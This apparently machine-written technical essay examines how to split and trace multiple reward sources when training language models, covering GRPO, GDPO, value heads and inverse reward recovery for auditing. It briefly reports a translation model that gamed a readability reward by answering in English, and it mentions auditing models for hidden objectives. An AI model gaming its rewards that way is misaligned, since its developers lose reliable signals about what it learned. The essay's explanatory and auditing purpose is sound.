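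Inspecting a finished policy cannot recover reward labels that training never used. For example, two robots might start with the same network and the same random numbers, and receive the same stairs penalty of 10. If one designer labels the penalty as 10 for falling and the other as 6 for injury and 4 for noise, both networks still get the same updates and end with the same weights. The only way to find out which labels apply is to check the reward code or ask its designer.

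## Can the method be applied to language models trained on several rewards?

Developers of language models usually have the reward-source labels that someone inspecting a finished policy lacks. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model's rule for choosing tokens is the policy. Separate programs or models then score the answer for correctness, format, length, safety or how much people would like it, and training usually adds these scores together. Each score is a reward source, and developers can record the scores separately before adding them.

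Sometimes the explanation also needs to record the weight given to each reward. *Pragma-VL* (2026) describes a reward model that scores helpfulness and safety separately, then combines the scores into one number for training. The weights depend on the question, so the scores alone don't show how much each contributed to the total.

### One value output per reward

The method is easiest to adapt to training methods that include a value model. PPO training of language models often uses an extra output, called a value head, to predict the remaining reward from the text so far. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this prediction includes a penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. The proof that component values add up holds for text as well as robots, so the value head can have one output per reward source. The penalty needs its own output, as the entropy bonus does in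 SAC-D.

Suppose a model halfway through a maths problem can either answer at once or check its working first. Answering at once has an expected reward of 0.7 for correctness and 1.0 for staying short, a total of 1.7. Checking first has 0.8 for correctness and 0.6 for staying short, a total of 1.4. Answering at once has the higher total because it gains 0.4 in the length reward and loses only 0.1 in correctness. A value head gives values for a text, not for each possible next token, so the developer would have to add the opening words of each option to the text and read the outputs there.

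An investigator can also estimate these figures by averaging repeated runs, as with a robot in a simulator. This is easy with text because the model can restart from any point in an answer. But if the model uses outside tools, the investigator must also restore them to their state at that point.

The best evidence that separate outputs help training comes from image generation, and language models may behave differently. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that using a separate value output for each reward gave better results on all three rewards than using a single output for all of them.

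### Splitting a score that compares answers

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, has no value model. For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average total reward from the answer's total and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Every token in the answer gets that score. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

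The score can still be split by source. Write r_c(i) for the reward that answer i receives from source c, and σ for the standard deviation of the totals. The part from source c is

A_c(i) = ( r_c(i) − average of r_c over the group ) / σ

These parts add up exactly to the answer's score because σ is the same for every source. Suppose four answers to one prompt earn the following rewards:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | Score | From correctness | From format |
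|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | +0.71 | +0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | +0.71 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Answer 2 is correct, but its score is zero, so this update does not encourage it. The split shows that the missing format cancels the credit for being correct.

These parts differ from component values because they compare rewards that particular answers have already received, and they describe one training update rather than the finished model's choice. They also depend on the rest of the group. If all four answers were correct, correctness would contribute zero to every score. The correctness reward could still matter to training, because without it, later updates for format or length might make the model less accurate and no reward would counteract that.

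Leaving out a source also changes the standard deviation, σ. With correctness alone, σ is 0.5, so answer 2 would score 1 instead of the 0.71 in the table. To find out what the update would have been without the format reward, a developer therefore has to recalculate the scores instead of deleting a column.

Value models may become more common again. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that the average reward of eight answers was a poor estimate of the value of partial answers, and that methods with a value model learned from fewer samples.

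### How separate normalisation changes the weights

In GRPO, a reward that varies widely between answers affects the score more than one that varies little. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves this for very large groups. When the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the score is its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the paper's example, two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the score. The paper proposes normalising each reward separately before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

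They tested this on English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability of a small Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. With separate normalisation, readability reached only 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, but an AI judge preferred the result to the original model's translation 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 35.6 per cent for GRPO.

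In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also normalise each reward separately, then rescale the sums across the whole training batch. They wanted to stop GRPO from giving different combinations of rewards the same score. When there are two rewards and one of two answers earns neither, GRPO gives the other answer the same score whether it earns one or both. Group reward-decoupled normalisation, or GDPO, gives it twice the score for earning both that it gives for earning one.

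GDPO doesn't remove the cancellation in the table, however. Correctness and format both have a standard deviation of 0.5 there, so the four scores before rescaling become 2, 0, 0 and −2. Three answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 from one source and 0, 0, 1 from another would all score zero, because the normalised rewards are opposites. Liu and colleagues claim that these scores would be non-zero. A developer who uses GDPO still has to keep each source's part of the score to see where the parts cancel.

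Separate normalisation can also reverse the order of two answers. Suppose answer 4 had the right format too, so that only answer 2 got the format wrong:

| Answer | Correctness | Format | GRPO score | Separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1 + 0.58 = 1.58 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 − 1.73 = −0.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −1 + 0.58 = −0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −1 + 0.58 = −0.42 |

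Separate normalisation divides each reward by its own standard deviation, so a right answer is worth 2 and the right format 2.31. The correct answer now ranks below two wrong ones. The rarer a failure is within a group, the larger its penalty, whatever weight the designer intended. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, treats this sensitivity to the separate rewards as an advantage, because answers with equal totals no longer have to get equal scores. That is reasonable if the designer wants every reward to count, but the relative weights of the rewards now change from prompt to prompt.

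GRPO also discourages the correct answer here, because the answer's score of −0.58 is the sum of +1.15 for correctness and −1.73 for format. *AnchorCredit* (2026) identifies the same kind of conflict in tasks where one response contains several outputs to check, such as the attributes of a product. A single score for the whole response can oppose the training signal for one of its outputs.

### Does separate normalisation train better models?

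Liu and colleagues report better results with GDPO than with GRPO on most of their tests. Over five training runs of a small Qwen model that learned to call software tools, average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO. The share of answers in the right format was 80.7 per cent with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. On problems from the AIME maths competition, a small DeepSeek model reached 29.4 per cent accuracy with GDPO and 23.1 per cent with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. Before this training, the model had scored 29.8 per cent but exceeded the limit on more than nine answers in ten.

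An independent comparison, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains. It tested both methods on two models that had to follow several instructions at once. GDPO's average was only 0.1 to 0.3 points higher, less than the variation between runs. Its gains on writing database queries were somewhat larger, at 0.6 and 2.0 points.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) is more negative. None of its four runs with variants of GDPO beat a baseline with a single combined score. This is weak evidence against the method, since one run was unstable and another ran out of memory. The paper's diagnosis is more useful. It concludes that normalising every reward separately diluted the signal from correctness, and it recommends giving the secondary rewards only for correct answers.

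Liu and colleagues also tested this remedy, after finding that halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often a larger DeepSeek model exceeded the limit. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, the model's AIME accuracy under GDPO rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Because the new length reward also depends on correctness, its part of the score no longer measures only a preference for short answers. The designer must choose how to label it, as with the reward for delivering an intact parcel.

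Normalisation can remove a weight's effect entirely. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines language-model agents that receive a shaping reward at every step. If nothing else varies in the group, shaping rewards of 0 and 1 become scores of −1 and 1 after normalisation, and so do rewards of 0 and 0.01. Reducing the weight therefore changes nothing until other rewards vary by a similar amount. The shaping rewards cancel over a whole run, which would usually keep them from distorting the policy, but GRPO normalises each step, so the cancellation doesn't give that protection here.

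### Tracing each reward to parts of an answer

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each of two rewards influenced a language model's updates during training. Neither reward requires people to supply correct answers. One rewards agreement with the model's other answers to the same question, and the other rewards the model's confidence in its own words. For each reward, the researchers calculated at every training step how the training objective would change with the log-probability of each token. The two results add up to the main part of the update, which excludes the penalties that limit how far the model changes.

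Adding the rewards before normalising made the push from confidence 10 to 20 times as large as the push from agreement. Normalising them separately made the two pushes similar in size. The imbalance also affected accuracy on school maths problems, which after 280 steps was 67.2 per cent with separate normalisation and 46.5 per cent without it. But a developer could get nearly the same ratio from the scores and the lengths of the answers, without measuring the pushes, because each token's push is the answer's score for that reward multiplied by a factor that is the same for both rewards. The sizes of the pushes also don't show whether the two rewards push in the same direction.

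All these scores apply to whole answers. To find the tokens that matter to each reward, Zhai and colleagues use the information that the scoring programs rely on. For a database query, this is the required format, any error message the query produced, and a correct query for reference. The model processes its own finished answer once with all this information in the prompt and once without the information for one reward. The tokens whose predicted probabilities differ most between the two runs are the most relevant to that reward.

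In one example, the model wrote a query for a table called "telefone", which didn't exist. The correct name was "phone". Leaving out the error message changed the predictions mainly at the wrong name, so most of the penalty for a query that wouldn't run went there. The weight of token t for reward c is

w_c(t) = (1 − β) + β × (relevance of t to c) / (average relevance to c)

With β = 0.5, a token with three times the average relevance gets a weight of 2, and an irrelevant one gets 0.5. The weights average 1, so each reward's total credit for the answer stays the same. Compared with GDPO, this weighting raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.3 to 68.6 per cent for one model and from 71.6 to 73.2 per cent for a larger one.

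Like an influence predictor, this method gives a separate number for each source and action. But the number measures how much a description of the check changes the model's prediction, not how much reward the model can expect. The method also uses information the model didn't have when it wrote the answer, such as the reference query. It can show a developer where a penalty belongs, but not why the model chose the wrong name.

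Three searches of the arXiv paper archive on 4 December 2026 found no study that trained influence predictors beside a language model, though one may exist. Anyone who builds such predictors will have to decide what the predictors should assume about the rest of the answer. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' MiniGrid predictors assume the best possible actions for each source. That assumption would probably be uninformative for text, because almost any unfinished answer can be continued in a way that corrects its mistakes and reaches the right result. The influence of correctness would therefore stay near its maximum until the last few words. It would be more informative to assume that the model continues in its usual way, which is the kind of assumption the Crafter predictors appear to make.

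### Working backwards from a trained model

When the rewards are unknown, an investigator can try to infer them from what the model writes. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, in *Insights from the Inverse*. They first trained the models with a known reward for avoiding toxic language, so they could compare the recovered reward with the original. To recover the reward, they used text from the models before and after this training. They trained a single layer on top of the base model's internal representation of each text to give non-toxic text a higher reward than toxic text.

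The recovered rewards classified 84.2 per cent of test sentences correctly for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger one, although the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent. These figures measure how well the recovered rewards detect toxicity rather than how closely they match the original reward. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original, but a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes. The researchers also chose toxic and non-toxic sentences for the comparison, so they already knew which property to look for, whereas an investigator who suspects a hidden objective wouldn't.

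Many different rewards fitted about equally well, as the identifiability theorems suggest. For the smaller model, eight versions of the reward saved during the recovery all performed well but assigned different amounts to sentences. Some mainly punished toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but explaining the trained model requires the original amounts.

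The recovered reward was still useful for training. On one test, the smaller model's rate of toxic output fell from 5.6 per cent to 4.2 per cent after training with the original reward, and to 4.1 per cent after training with the recovered one. The larger model's rate fell from 6.8 to 6.1 per cent with either reward.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over the reward weights that could explain why a model prefers some outputs to others, rather than a single reward. If the distribution is wide, very different rewards fit the same behaviour. A narrow distribution is more reassuring, but it depends on the features and starting assumptions that the investigator chose.

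Joselowitz and colleagues recovered only one reward, so their experiment doesn't test whether the method can separate several. If a developer trained a model with one reward for avoiding toxic language and another for politeness, an investigator would need sentences that are rude but not toxic, or politely worded but toxic, to tell the two rewards apart.
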